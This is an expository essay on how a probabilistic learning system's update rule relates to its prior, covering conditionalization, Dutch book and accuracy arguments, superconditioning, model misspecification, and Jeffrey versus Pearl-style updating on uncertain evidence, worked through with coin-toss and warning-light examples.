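# Specifying a Learning System's Update Rule Apart from Its Prior

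## What a prior and an update rule are

A learning system that works with probabilities needs a prior and an update rule. The prior is the set of probabilities the system holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. The update rule is a function that takes those probabilities and an input and returns new probabilities, called the posterior. On the orthodox Bayesian account, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, a designer who has specified the whole prior has nothing left to decide, because the prior already determines the system's response to every piece of evidence it could meet.

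*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley, 2005) describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's position, which he called radical probabilism, as denying both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that learning certainties is the only justified way to change one's mind. Some statisticians have also added a setting to the update rule that controls how strongly evidence changes beliefs. A trained neural network changes its predictions when new input arrives, although nobody wrote a prior for it. The update rule matters to designers because two systems that start with the same beliefs can reach different ones from the same evidence.

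### One coin

A coin has an unknown bias b, its long-run share of heads, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over that range, so it assigns probability 0.1 to a bias between 0.2 and 0.3, and the same to any other interval of that width.

The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. One head has likelihood 0.75 if b is 0.75, and 0.25 if b is 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so a single head triples the odds of the higher bias against the lower. For k heads in n tosses, in a particular order, the likelihood is b^k × (1 − b)^(n − k). Multiply the prior by this at every value of b, rescale so that the total is one, and the result is the posterior. The average of b under that posterior is the probability that the next toss lands heads, and it comes to

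(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after one head. After seven heads in ten tosses it is 8/12, which is also 2/3, but this estimate is firmer. One more tail would lower it only to 8/13, about 0.62, while a tail after the single head would return the estimate to 1/2. The formula behaves as if the system had seen one head and one tail before the experiment began.

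"Prior" has a narrow use and a wide one, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Statisticians often mean only the distribution of belief over the biases. The orthodox claim that the prior fixes the update requires the wide use, in which the prior also includes how probable each observation is under each bias. Suppose the system sees the coin through a sensor that misreads one toss in ten. With the same uniform distribution over biases, a reported head now raises the probability of heads on the next toss to about 0.63 instead of 0.67. The update rule is the same, but the system started with different beliefs about what a report of heads would indicate.

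### A relation between beliefs, and a policy for changing them

The table gives the uniform-prior system's probabilities for the first two tosses, then two ways it might respond to a head on the first.

| First two tosses | Before any toss | After a head, by conditionalization | After a head, by a rule that learns nothing about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
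| tails, heads | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional probability of a second head given a first is the probability of both (1/3) divided by the probability of the first (1/2), or 2/3. This follows from the "before" column alone, so it holds whether or not anyone ever tosses the coin.

Conditionalization is a policy for moving from the "before" column to a later one. It sets the new probability of a hypothesis H to the old probability of H given the evidence E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this into two steps: setting the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scaling up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. After the first toss lands heads, heads-heads remains twice as probable as heads-tails. This has some intuitive appeal, because a head on the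 first toss is equally compatible with both.

But the last column also sums to one and breaks no axiom, so a system that held the first set of beliefs on Monday and the last set on Tuesday was coherent on both days. Ian Hacking made this point in 1967 in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. The probability axioms and their consequences connect probabilities held at the same moment. They entail that the conditional probability is 2/3, but not that the system must move to 2/3 when the head appears. A learner who makes that move is relying on a further premise. Frank Ramsey took this premise for granted in an early statement of the rule, which Rescorla quotes in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*: one's belief in q after observing p should "obviously" equal one's earlier belief in q given p. Philosophers have since argued for the premise from betting losses and from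 accuracy, but these arguments support a norm separate from the axioms.

The norm also doesn't settle by itself which way a belief should move. If the probabilities in the "before" column are swapped, so that the two mixed sequences get 1/3 each and the two uniform ones 1/6 each, then conditionalizing on a first head lowers the system's probability that the second flip lands heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Someone who thinks heads are due to run out would update this way, and doing so is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that whether seeing a hundred black ravens raises or lowers confidence that the next will be black depends on the prior. So neither the prior nor the rule can replace the other, even for someone who thinks only one rule is permissible.

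Gallow's norm is called a policy because it is about dispositions. Under it, someone whose experience justifies certainty in a proposition, and in nothing further, should be disposed to conditionalize on that proposition. A move from 1/2 to 2/3 after a head fits conditionalization, but it also fits a rule that goes to 2/3 however the coin lands. To tell the two apart, a tester has to find out what the system would have done after a tail.

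### What conditionalization assumes

Four assumptions together yield the rule:

1. Coherence: at each time, the system's beliefs obey the probability axioms.
2. Change only through observation: nothing else alters the beliefs.
3. Certainty: the system gives probability 1 to whatever it has observed.
4. Rigidity: learning about E leaves the probabilities conditional on E, and on not-E, unchanged.

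The derivation takes three lines.

1. By coherence, new P(H) = new P(H and E) + new P(H and not-E).
2. By certainty, new P(E) = 1, so the last term is zero and new P(H) = new P(H | E).
3. By rigidity, new P(H | E) = old P(H | E), so new P(H) = old P(H | E).

The derivation relies mainly on line 3. Once the system is coherent and certain of E, keeping the probabilities conditional on E fixed is the same as conditionalizing on E, so the derivation won't persuade anyone who doubted the rule. It is useful for identifying where the disagreement lies. The last column of the table violates only rigidity, because the probability of a second head given a first changes from 2/3 to 1/2. The three lines don't use the assumption that beliefs change only through observation. That assumption extends the rule from one kind of change to every change.

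A system can become certain of a proposition and still violate rigidity, as an example of Rescorla's shows. Suppose a system thinks a vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4, and some other colour with probability 1/2. Given that the vase is blue or green, it assigns probability 1/4 to the combined claim that the vase is green and a separate fair coin landed heads. The system then sees the vase in dim light, and its probabilities change to 0.99 for green, 0.01 for blue, and zero for any other colour. The strongest proposition it has become certain of is that the vase is blue or green. The sensible probability for the combined claim is now half of 0.99, or 0.495. Conditionalizing on "blue or green" would instead give that claim probability 1/4 and put blue and green back at even odds, losing most of what the system learned by looking.

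Rescorla repairs the norm by adding a causal condition. Conditionalization applies when becoming certain of E causes the whole change in belief, and in the vase case something else was also shifting belief from blue to green. He argues that most published statements of the rule leave this condition out. The omission matters to a designer because a specification that reads "conditionalize on whatever the system has become certain of" gives the wrong answer in the vase case. Jeffrey updating, which moves a proposition to a new probability short of certainty, is the usual tool for such cases. Rigidity may also fail in a deeper way. Bradley argues that a change in belief can itself give grounds for changing a conditional belief, and concludes that conditioning methods are better thought of as tools of judgement than as valid rules of inference.

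Certainty can also be misplaced. If the sensor logs a head when the coin landed tails, and the system takes the log entry as proof of a head, conditionalization runs as before and still gives 2/3. Later evidence cannot undo the mistake by the same rule, because a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability through every further conditionalization. Rescorla thinks the norm should cover these cases anyway. Statisticians, economists and roboticists all feed fallible readings, such as carbon dates, into Bayesian models as if they were certain.

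Taken literally, the assumption that only observation changes belief rules out changing a belief by reasoning. Suppose the "tosses" come from a random-number program whose code and starting value the system already has. The system could begin by assigning a probability of 1/2 to an outcome of the next toss, run through the arithmetic, and end at 1 without observing anything new. But dropping the assumption altogether would also allow changes that have nothing to do with reasoning. Rescorla's list of events that can shift a person's degrees of belief includes both working out an argument and a bump on the head, so a designer who wants to permit the first and exclude the second will need some other test.

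### Four terms for judging a rule

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent assigns 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation, say heads and tails on the next toss. The agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if heads and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if tails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $5 either way. The fault is in beliefs held at one time. The entry notes that philosophers have also used bets to defend principles about how beliefs should evolve, but such an argument needs bets placed both before and after the evidence comes in.

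The martingale property, also called conservation of expected evidence, holds when a system's present belief equals the average of the future beliefs it expects to have. The uniform-prior system gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each on the first toss. Its probability of heads on the second toss will be 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, which average to its present 1/2. A rule that moves to 2/3 however the coin lands violates the property. A rule that moves to 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail satisfies it for heads on the second toss, because those also average 1/2, but violates it for the proposition that both tosses land heads. The system's present probability for that proposition is 1/3, while the average it expects to hold after the first toss is half of 0.9, or 0.45. Passing the check on one proposition is therefore weak evidence that a system conditionalizes.

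Exchangeability means that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. In the "before" column of the table, heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 1/6. Under the uniform prior, every sequence of ten tosses with seven heads has probability 1/1320. The prediction (k + 1)/(n + 2) therefore depends only on the two counts, and a system that predicts differently after the same tosses in another order cannot be using that prior.

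A system's model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. For example, a coin might land heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The uniform prior covers every fixed bias but no pattern of this kind. After 31 tosses, the formula gives heads a probability of 27/33, about 0.82, but the next 125 tosses are all tails. By the end of that run, the probability has fallen to 27/158, about 0.17, and the next 625 tosses are all heads. The system's estimate never converges, even though it conditionalizes correctly on every toss.

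### Three meanings of "specified separately"

The claim that an update rule can be specified apart from the prior can mean any of three things, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

They may mean that the designer is free to choose the rule once the prior is given. The designer fixes the "before" column and then decides whether a head should take the system to 2/3, 1/2 or some other value. Orthodox Bayesians reject this claim. Hacking's point shows that the axioms leave the choice open, but not that every choice is a good one.

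Or they may mean that the rule has settings of its own. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/2, for instance, makes each toss count as half a toss. The prior is still uniform, but the system's probability of heads is now 0.6 after one head and about 0.64 after seven heads in ten tosses. A power of 1 gives exact conditionalization. With any other power, the specification includes a number that the prior does not supply and that somebody has to choose.

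Finally, someone can write a rule without a prior. A programmer who codes the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) does this, perhaps without knowing that a uniform prior over biases gives exactly the same rule. Because that prior exists, an orthodox Bayesian need not object. A neural network trained on sequences of tosses is a harder case. Its weights compute some function from past tosses to a prediction, and anyone who wants to know which prior, if any, that function corresponds to has to work backwards from the outputs.

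## Deciding whether the prior already settles the update rule

The probability axioms allow a system to give H a probability of 0.8 conditional on E today, learn E tomorrow, and move to 0.6. Orthodox Bayesians think a system that plans to do this is making a mistake. They have tried to prove it using bets and measures of accuracy. If the proofs work, a designer who has written down a full prior can derive the update rule from it.

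Suppose a system monitors a machine with a warning light. Let E be the proposition that the light comes on in the next hour, and H the proposition that the machine has a fault. The system assigns E probability 0.5 and H probability 0.8 conditional on E. It therefore assigns probability 0.4 to the light coming on when there is a fault, 0.1 to the light coming on when there is no fault, and 0.5 to the light staying off. But it plans to assign H probability 0.6 if the light comes on.

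### Betting against the plan

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against plans of this kind, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The book is diachronic, meaning that some of the bets come before the evidence and some after. A bookie who knows the system's plan makes up to three trades:

1. Before the hour starts, the bookie sells the system a ticket for $80. If the light comes on, the ticket pays $100 for a fault and nothing otherwise. If the light stays off, the bookie refunds the $80.
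2. At the same time, the bookie sells the system a $10 ticket that pays $20 if the light comes on.
3. If the light does come on, the bookie buys the first ticket back for $60.

Each price is fair by the probabilities the system holds when it trades. If the light comes on, the system loses $20 on the first ticket and gains $10 on the second, for a net loss of $10. If the light stays off, it gets its $80 back but loses the $10 it paid for the second ticket. Without the second ticket, it would break even whenever the light stayed off, so the loss would not be certain. If the system planned to move above 0.8, the bookie would buy the first ticket instead of selling it. With $100 tickets, the sure loss is $100 × P(E) × the gap between the planned probability and the conditional one.

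A system can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but its valuations still conflict. It values the first ticket at $80 on the condition that the light comes on, but plans to value it at $60 once it does. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) likewise interprets dynamic incoherence as a sign of incompatible evaluations of one learning situation.

### Accuracy in expectation and in every case

The accuracy arguments use a penalty for inaccuracy instead of money. Let the penalty for a probability be its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. By the system's present beliefs, reporting 0.8 after the light comes on has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and reporting 0.6 has one of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. The expected penalty for any report r is 0.16 + (r − 0.8)², so 0.8 minimizes it. The light comes on half the time, so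 before the hour begins, planning to move to 0.6 instead of 0.8 adds 0.02 to the expected penalty.

Greaves and Wallace (2006) generalized this in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proving that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only update rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to hold given beliefs in a given state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives a version of the result from strong propriety, the condition that when expected scores are calculated using any probability function, that function scores better than every rival.

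Squared error meets that condition for a single probability, but absolute error does not. With absolute error, the expected penalty is 0.32 for reporting 0.8, 0.44 for 0.6, and 0.20 for 1. A system that minimized absolute error would become certain of a fault based on a light that it thinks is misleading one time in five.

That reason for rejecting absolute error assumes that 0.8 was the right answer. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, reviews an independent argument for propriety, which he traces to Oddie. One of its premises is that nobody may change their beliefs without receiving evidence. A radical probabilist who thinks a system may change its mind by reasoning can reject that premise, so the argument assumes part of what is in dispute. Gallow also criticises the standard accuracy arguments, in which a learner first becomes certain of E and then stops counting its accuracy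 in cases where E is false. He thinks the first step relies on a norm about evidence that the pursuit of accuracy can't explain.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out Brown's practical version of the expected-value argument, which judges an update rule by the actions it leads to. Suppose a $70 repair contract pays $100 if there is a fault. The system now expects to gain $10 by buying the contract after the light comes on, but with its probability of a fault at 0.6, it will turn the contract down. Its plan therefore costs $5 in expectation. If the contract cost $50, the system would buy it at either probability and the plan would cost nothing. This is why Brown's proof shows only that conditionalization always does at least as well as any other rule, and sometimes does better.

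All of these expectations evaluate the system's new beliefs using its old ones. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew removed that dependence in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2020) by scoring a prior and an updating plan together and looking for another pair that is more accurate in every possible case. Such a pair exists for the monitoring system. The table adds the prior's squared errors over the three possibilities to the squared errors of the beliefs held at the end of the hour.

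| | Light, fault | Light, no fault | No light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total error, moving to 0.6 after a light | 0.940 | 1.940 | 0.420 |
| Rival prior | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Total error, conditionalizing to 2/3 after a light | 0.927 | 1.933 | 0.405 |

The rival is closer to the truth whatever happens. In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) found a counterexample to one claim in Briggs and Pettigrew's general theorem. This showed that their argument was unsound as published, and Nielsen then looked for ways to repair it. The table doesn't depend on the theorem, because arithmetic is enough to check it.

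However, the dominance argument shows only that the prior and plan don't fit together, not which of the two should change. The system could keep its plan and change its prior to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and moving to 0.6 would then be conditionalization. A designer who is more confident in the rule than in the prior can use the argument to find a prior that fits the rule. So the argument supports the claim that the prior and the rule must match, which is weaker than the claim that the prior comes first.

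### What the arguments take for granted

All of these arguments apply to a plan that covers every piece of evidence the system might receive, and the bookie has to know that plan before trading starts. Suppose instead that nobody can tell whether the system will move to 0.6 or 0.95 when the light comes on. If it moves to 0.95, the bookie has to pay $95 to buy the first ticket back, and the system finishes $25 ahead.

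A bookie can still exploit a system whose update is unpredictable. If the system might move to either 0.6 or 0.7, both values are below 0.8, so the bookie can sell it the first ticket for $80 and buy it back for at most $70. If the bookie also sells the system a $5 ticket that pays $10 if the light comes on, the system loses at least $5 in every case. If the system might instead move to 0.6 or 1 with equal probability, the average is 0.8 and the bookie can't guarantee a profit this way. Betting arguments therefore require planned updates to follow conditionalization, but require unplanned ones to satisfy only the martingale property.

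The standard arguments also work only if whatever a system becomes certain of is true. Rescorla pointed this out and gave a Dutch book argument that doesn't need the assumption, and in 2020 Pettigrew extended the accuracy-dominance argument in the same way. These versions also apply to the case of the misread sensor.

The arguments are less useful for a system that has already departed from its plan. Suppose the light came on and the system wrongly moved to 0.6 instead of 0.8. A second warning then arrives, twice as probable if there is a fault as if there isn't. Conditionalizing from 0.6 gives 0.75, which preserves the error, whereas conditionalizing from 0.8 gives about 0.89. Meacham argues in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that no standard reading of conditionalization requires the system to correct the error. In the alternative he examines, a system keeps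 a fixed starting function, the ur-prior, and at each moment conditionalizes it on all the evidence it then has. A designer can build this by storing the original prior and a log of the evidence, and recomputing the system's beliefs from them instead of updating its latest beliefs.

The last assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) considers what happens without it. Externalists, in Gallow's sense, think that people can't always tell from their evidence what their total evidence is. In one of his cases, someone looks briefly under one of three cups for a ball. The person might learn "the ball is not under cup 1" or "the ball is not under cup 2", and both can be true at once.

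A pointer with four equally likely positions shows the harm. When the pointer is at 1 or 2, a sensor reports "not 4", and when it is at 3 or 4, the sensor reports "not 1". Every report is true. Conditionalizing on "not 4" leaves positions 1, 2 and 3, so the probability that the pointer is at 2 or 3 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Conditionalizing on "not 1" also raises it to 2/3. The system therefore becomes more confident that the pointer is at 2 or 3 whatever the sensor reports. A bookie can buy a ticket from the system that pays $100 if the pointer is at 2 or 3, paying $50 before the report, and sell it back for $66.67 afterward. Gallow credits Bernhard Salow with the general result that an externalist who conditionalizes can design an experiment that is certain to raise confidence in a chosen claim, true or false. Gallow concludes that externalists should reject conditionalization, and proposes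 a replacement that agrees with it whenever the evidence does identify itself.

The internalists Gallow describes would instead add to the evidence. They hold that a rational person who looks under a cup also learns how their own beliefs have changed, and that these changes are mutually exclusive. The pointer system can do something similar if its model includes which report arrived. "Not 4" arrives only at positions 1 and 2, so conditionalizing on its arrival leaves the middle at 1/2. This fix is easy for a machine that logs its inputs, and a specification should call for conditionalizing on the arrival of a report instead of on its content. The externalist's objection still applies to a system that can't tell, from the inside, which input it received. Huttegger doubts that such cases are genuine learning, because they lead to biased inquiries and sure losses, but he doesn't think his reasons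 are decisive.

### Whether a programmed update can be unforeseeable

Radical probabilists accept the Dutch book argument only for planned updates. If a system knows in advance how it would respond to E, its update must be rigid, leaving its conditional probabilities unchanged. This means conditionalization if it will become certain of E and Jeffrey updating if it will only become more confident. Otherwise, it may also change its conditional probabilities, as long as the possible changes satisfy the martingale property.

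This leaves people a lot of freedom, since they rarely know how they will react to a surprise. An orthodox Bayesian can object that a machine has no such freedom, because whoever programs its update rule has specified its response to every input, and anyone with the code can run it to see where the system ends up. On this view, the exemption for unforeseen updates never applies to a designer's work.

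The reply is that having the code is different from having its results. Suppose the monitoring system detects the light, spends an hour simulating the machine, and lowers its probability of a fault to 0.6. It observed nothing new during the simulation. Its programmers determined every step in advance, but the system could not have used the answer before computing it, and if it had known the answer would be 0.6, it would have assigned 0.6 already. In the meantime, a bookie with a faster computer could win money from it, but so could a bookie who had opened the machine and looked. A Dutch book is supposed to show that an agent is irrational given its own information, and a loss to someone better informed doesn't show that.

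The reply works for changes that come from a system's own unfinished computations. It doesn't cover a line of code that moves the probability of a fault to 0.6 whenever the light comes on, because the system can read that line as easily as the bookie can. So a designer can sort updates by how much computation the system would need to predict them. Immediate responses to listed inputs have to match the prior. Results of long calculations don't have to, but they must not drift predictably. If the system expects the simulations to give a lower estimate, on average, than its first one, the first estimate is too high.

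In mathematics this is more than a loophole, because a reasoner there gets much of its information by computing. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, wrote in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that no computable Bayesian prior over logical claims can converge on a single coherent distribution when it updates on logical statements. Demski called such a prior trollable, because someone who chooses the order in which it updates on provable statements can push its probabilities up and down as often as they like while asserting only truths. He also reported a construction by Sam Eisenstat that avoids the problem, so the result counts against conditionalizing on the statements themselves and leaves room for other Bayesian designs. Logical induction sets probabilities for mathematical claims with a simulated market and doesn't conditionalize on a prior at all.

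### A coin outside the model

The tests so far concern whether a system's beliefs and plans fit together. A system can pass them all and still learn badly if its model leaves out the truth, as another of Demski's examples shows. In it, a system considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each probability 1/2. The coin is fair, so neither hypothesis is true.

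Each head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so it doubles the odds in that hypothesis's favour, and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, the odds of the second hypothesis against the first are

2^(heads − tails)

For a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is a random walk. It strays further and further from zero but, with probability one, keeps returning and crossing to the other side. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 94 per cent chance that the system assigns at least 99.6 per cent probability to one of its two false hypotheses. Given enough time, it will assign as much to the other, then switch back, and so on forever. Its forecast for the next toss is usually close to 1/3 or 2/3, with an expected squared error of about 0.278, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2. Raising the likelihoods to a power below one, as tempered updating does, slows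 the swings but doesn't end them.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* discusses the same type of coin, with an agent who allows only for a bias towards heads or towards tails. It concludes that the Bayesian approach tends to confirm a false model as the data grow, and treats this as an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference in science.

The orthodox reply is that the result followed from the system's prior. The prior gave a fair coin probability zero, so the system was certain that the coin was one of the two biased kinds, and each update was right given that certainty. The remedy is a prior that gives a fair coin some probability, even a small one. If the system had started with 1 per cent, and heads and tails had stayed level, the fair-coin hypothesis would have reached even odds after about 80 tosses. *Deceptive Credences*, by Gong, Kadane and colleagues, describes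 the familiar theorem behind this reply: under a variety of conditions, a Bayesian who conditionalizes on more and more evidence will almost surely converge on the truth. The paper then examines ways in which the convergence fails.

"Almost surely" here means with probability one, and in the usual subjective reading the probability is the agent's own. The two-hypothesis system can prove that its beliefs will settle, because it gives zero probability to the coin that would keep them moving. Adding a fair coin to the prior fixes this case, but a coin with a bias of 0.45 would still be outside the model. A prior over every fixed bias leaves out coins whose bias changes. A real system is smaller than the world it models, so its designer can't keep adding hypotheses until nothing is missing. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't help either, because conditionalization needs the probability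 of each toss under that hypothesis, and the label doesn't supply one.

The system could at least detect the problem. By the martingale property, a belief at 0.01 should have no more than about a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 0.99. Ten complete reversals in a row would have a probability of around 1 in 10^20 under the system's own prior. An engineer would discard the model at that point. Conditionalization can't discard it, because it only moves probability between the two hypotheses and can't raise a third from zero. A radical probabilist would let the system lose confidence in both before it has a replacement. So the prior settles how a system moves among its hypotheses, but the designer still has to decide what it should do when all of them predict badly.

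### When an update counts as non-Bayesian

The monitoring system's move to 0.6 looked like a clear violation of conditionalization. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved a theorem in 1982 that makes the verdict less clear. They asked when a shift from old probabilities P to new probabilities P′ could have come from conditionalizing in some larger space, which contains propositions that the original model lacks. The answer is that it could have done so exactly when there is a number B, at least 1, such that

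P′(w) ≤ B × P(w)

for every possibility w. With finitely many possibilities, this means only that nothing moves from zero to a positive probability. The name for conditionalizing in the larger space is superconditioning.

The shift to 0.6 passes the test. It takes the probability of a light with a fault from 0.4 to 0.6, that of a light without a fault from 0.1 to 0.4, and that of no light from 0.5 to 0. The largest ratio of new to old is 4, for a light without a fault, so B can be 4. Suppose there is also a further signal, perhaps a particular flicker, that occurs every time the light comes on without a fault, in three-eighths of the cases where it comes on with a fault, and never when it stays off. The signal's probability is 0.4 × 3/8 + 0.1 = 0.25, and conditionalizing on it gives a fault probability of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. An observer who sees only the light and the new probability therefore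 can't rule out that the system is an orthodox Bayesian that conditionalized on the flicker.

But the flicker occurs in only half of the cases where the light comes on, while the system in the Dutch book planned to move to 0.6 in all of them. Huttegger's extension of the theorem to sets of possible responses separates the two cases. A set of possible posteriors can come from conditionalizing on a partition, in some larger space, exactly when the prior is a weighted average of them. The system's plan has two possible posteriors. One assigns 0.6 to a light with a fault and 0.4 to a light without one, and the other assigns probability 1 to no light. No mixture of the two yields the prior, because every mixture keeps light with a fault and light without one in the ratio 3 to 2, and the prior has them at 4 to 1. If the system instead moved to 0.6 in half of the cases where the light came on, and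 to certainty of a fault in the other half, the average would equal the prior. So a whole policy may have no Bayesian redescription, even though a single update almost always does.

The same idea applies to a machine with several layers. Huttegger recounts that Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose probabilities seem to its engineer to shift without any proposition to account for them, while the machine conditionalizes at a finer level, in its own code. Huttegger gives a condition for when this is possible, but meeting it doesn't show that the shift was reasonable. In one of his examples, a system can end up with either of two posteriors, each of which gives probability 0.9 to the system holding the other. Even though these posteriors are so wrong about themselves, they have a superconditioning model, provided the prior is an average of the two. Huttegger therefore treats the existence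 of such a model as at most necessary for rational learning, not sufficient.

Economists face the same problem when they test whether people break Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) reports Shmaya and Yariv's 2016 result that a set of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule whenever the prior lies strictly inside the range that the posteriors span. For a single proposition, this means strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors. Suppose an experimenter tells a system that a signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and the system moves from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4 instead of to 0.8 or 0.2. A perfect Bayesian would make the same moves if it thought the signal was right 60 per cent of the time, so the apparent underreaction doesn't show that the system breaks Bayes' rule. To call the system non-Bayesian, the experimenter has to state a model, including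 how reliable the system takes the signal to be, and the verdict holds only relative to that model.

If an analyst may attribute any model to an agent, saying that the agent breaks Bayes' rule means almost nothing. Noor and Yang give the claim some meaning by restricting the models the analyst may use. They assume a Bayesian agent who suspects that the signal may not come from the advertised source. In their example, the signal is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so an agent who starts at 0.5 and trusts the source completely moves to 2/3 either way. Suppose instead that the agent initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to the message being a scam, which would ask for money regardless of need. The family member's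 message then raises the probability of need to about 0.64, but the acquaintance's message leaves it at 0.50 because almost every such message would be a scam.

If a tester scales all the likelihoods of a signal down by the same factor, a Bayesian agent that trusts its source won't change its posterior. The same is true of all the prominent non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare. A system whose posterior does change may therefore be following Bayes' rule exactly while believing that its source is unreliable.

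## Choosing the form in which evidence enters

Most evidence is somewhat uncertain, as when the reader of a text message cannot be sure who sent it, so an update rule needs a way to handle that uncertainty. A designer can give the rule a proposition to treat as certain, a new probability for a proposition, or a likelihood ratio.

*Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning* (Jacobs, 2025) gives a case in which the choice matters a great deal. One patient in ten has a disease. A test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 5 per cent of people who don't, so 13.5 per cent of all results are positive. A doctor reads one result in bad light and is only 80 per cent sure that it is positive. Let H be the proposition that the patient has the disease, and E the proposition that the result is positive.

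If the doctor could read the result clearly, conditionalization would apply:

new P(H) = old P(H | E)

This gives 67 per cent after a positive result and about 1 per cent after a negative one. The format suits a system whose model contains a proposition for whatever evidence arrived and gives that proposition a probability under each hypothesis.

Jeffrey updating treats the 80 per cent as the new probability of E, written x:

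new P(H) = x × old P(H | E) + (1 − x) × old P(H | not-E)

The disease now has a probability of 54 per cent. Konek's *The Art of Learning* lists Jeffrey's two conditions for using the rule. The learner must take x at face value, and the update must be rigid, as it is when the experience bears only on whether E is true.

Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, takes a likelihood ratio L for E against not-E. The system multiplies the probability of every possibility in which E is true by L, then rescales:

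new P(H) = [L × old P(H and E) + old P(H and not-E)] / [L × old P(E) + old P(not-E)]

If the doctor's "80 per cent sure" is treated as a likelihood ratio of 4:1, the probability of disease is 26 per cent. The model does not have to include a description of what the doctor saw. This format therefore suits evidence whose strength someone can judge even though no one can state its probability under each hypothesis.

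Jacobs thinks it is unclear when to use which rule, and in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) he criticizes most earlier comparisons for their reluctance to take a stand. In the doctor's case, at least, the choice depends on whether the 80 per cent already accounts for how rare positive results are. If it doesn't, the doctor means that a result with this appearance is four times as likely to be positive as negative when both kinds are equally common. That is a likelihood ratio, and because positive results are rare, the probability that this one is positive rises only to 38 per cent. If the 80 per cent does account for their rarity, Jeffrey's rule is right, and the appearance of the result was evidence of about 26:1. A specification that accepts "confidence scores" without defining which of these they are will be badly wrong about some of its inputs.

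### Two updates in two orders

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of two correlated propositions, A and B. It then receives one piece of evidence about each. The table gives percentages.

| | Start | B to 60, then A to 60 | A to 60, then B to 60 | Ratio of 3:2 for each, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 43 |
| A, not B | 20 | 18.5 | 20 | 19 |
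| B, not A | 20 | 20 | 18.5 | 19 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Moving B to 60 per cent also raises A to 52 per cent, because the two are correlated. The second Jeffrey update therefore multiplies the odds of A by only about 1.38, whereas the first multiplied the odds of B by 1.5. It also raises B to 61.5 per cent, so only the proposition updated last is at the stated 60. If the designer wants both at 60, the system can keep alternating between the two updates until the table settles at about 41, 19, 19 and 21 per cent. With virtual evidence, each update multiplies the odds by 1.5 whatever their current value, so the order of the updates does not affect the result.

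Whether order dependence is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. If the later figure comes from someone who took the earlier evidence into account, it should override the earlier figure. If the two figures report separate observations, the order in which the system received them is incidental and shouldn't affect the result.

### What a new probability leaves out

How strongly the instruction "B is now 60 per cent" counts for or against B depends on the probability the system had already given B. If that probability was 50 per cent, the instruction amounts to evidence of 3:2 for B. If it was 30 per cent, the evidence is 3.5:1 for B, and if it was 80 per cent, the evidence is 8:3 against B.

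Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that the input should be a factor of this kind instead of a final probability. Carl Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that much of the worry about the order of updates came from representing identical learning by identical posteriors. If identical learning instead means identical Bayes factors, the ratios by which odds change, then Jeffrey updates commute as conditionalization does. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, states the resulting uniformity rule for two people who learn the same thing. Their odds between atomic events, the finest possibilities in the model, must change by the same factors.

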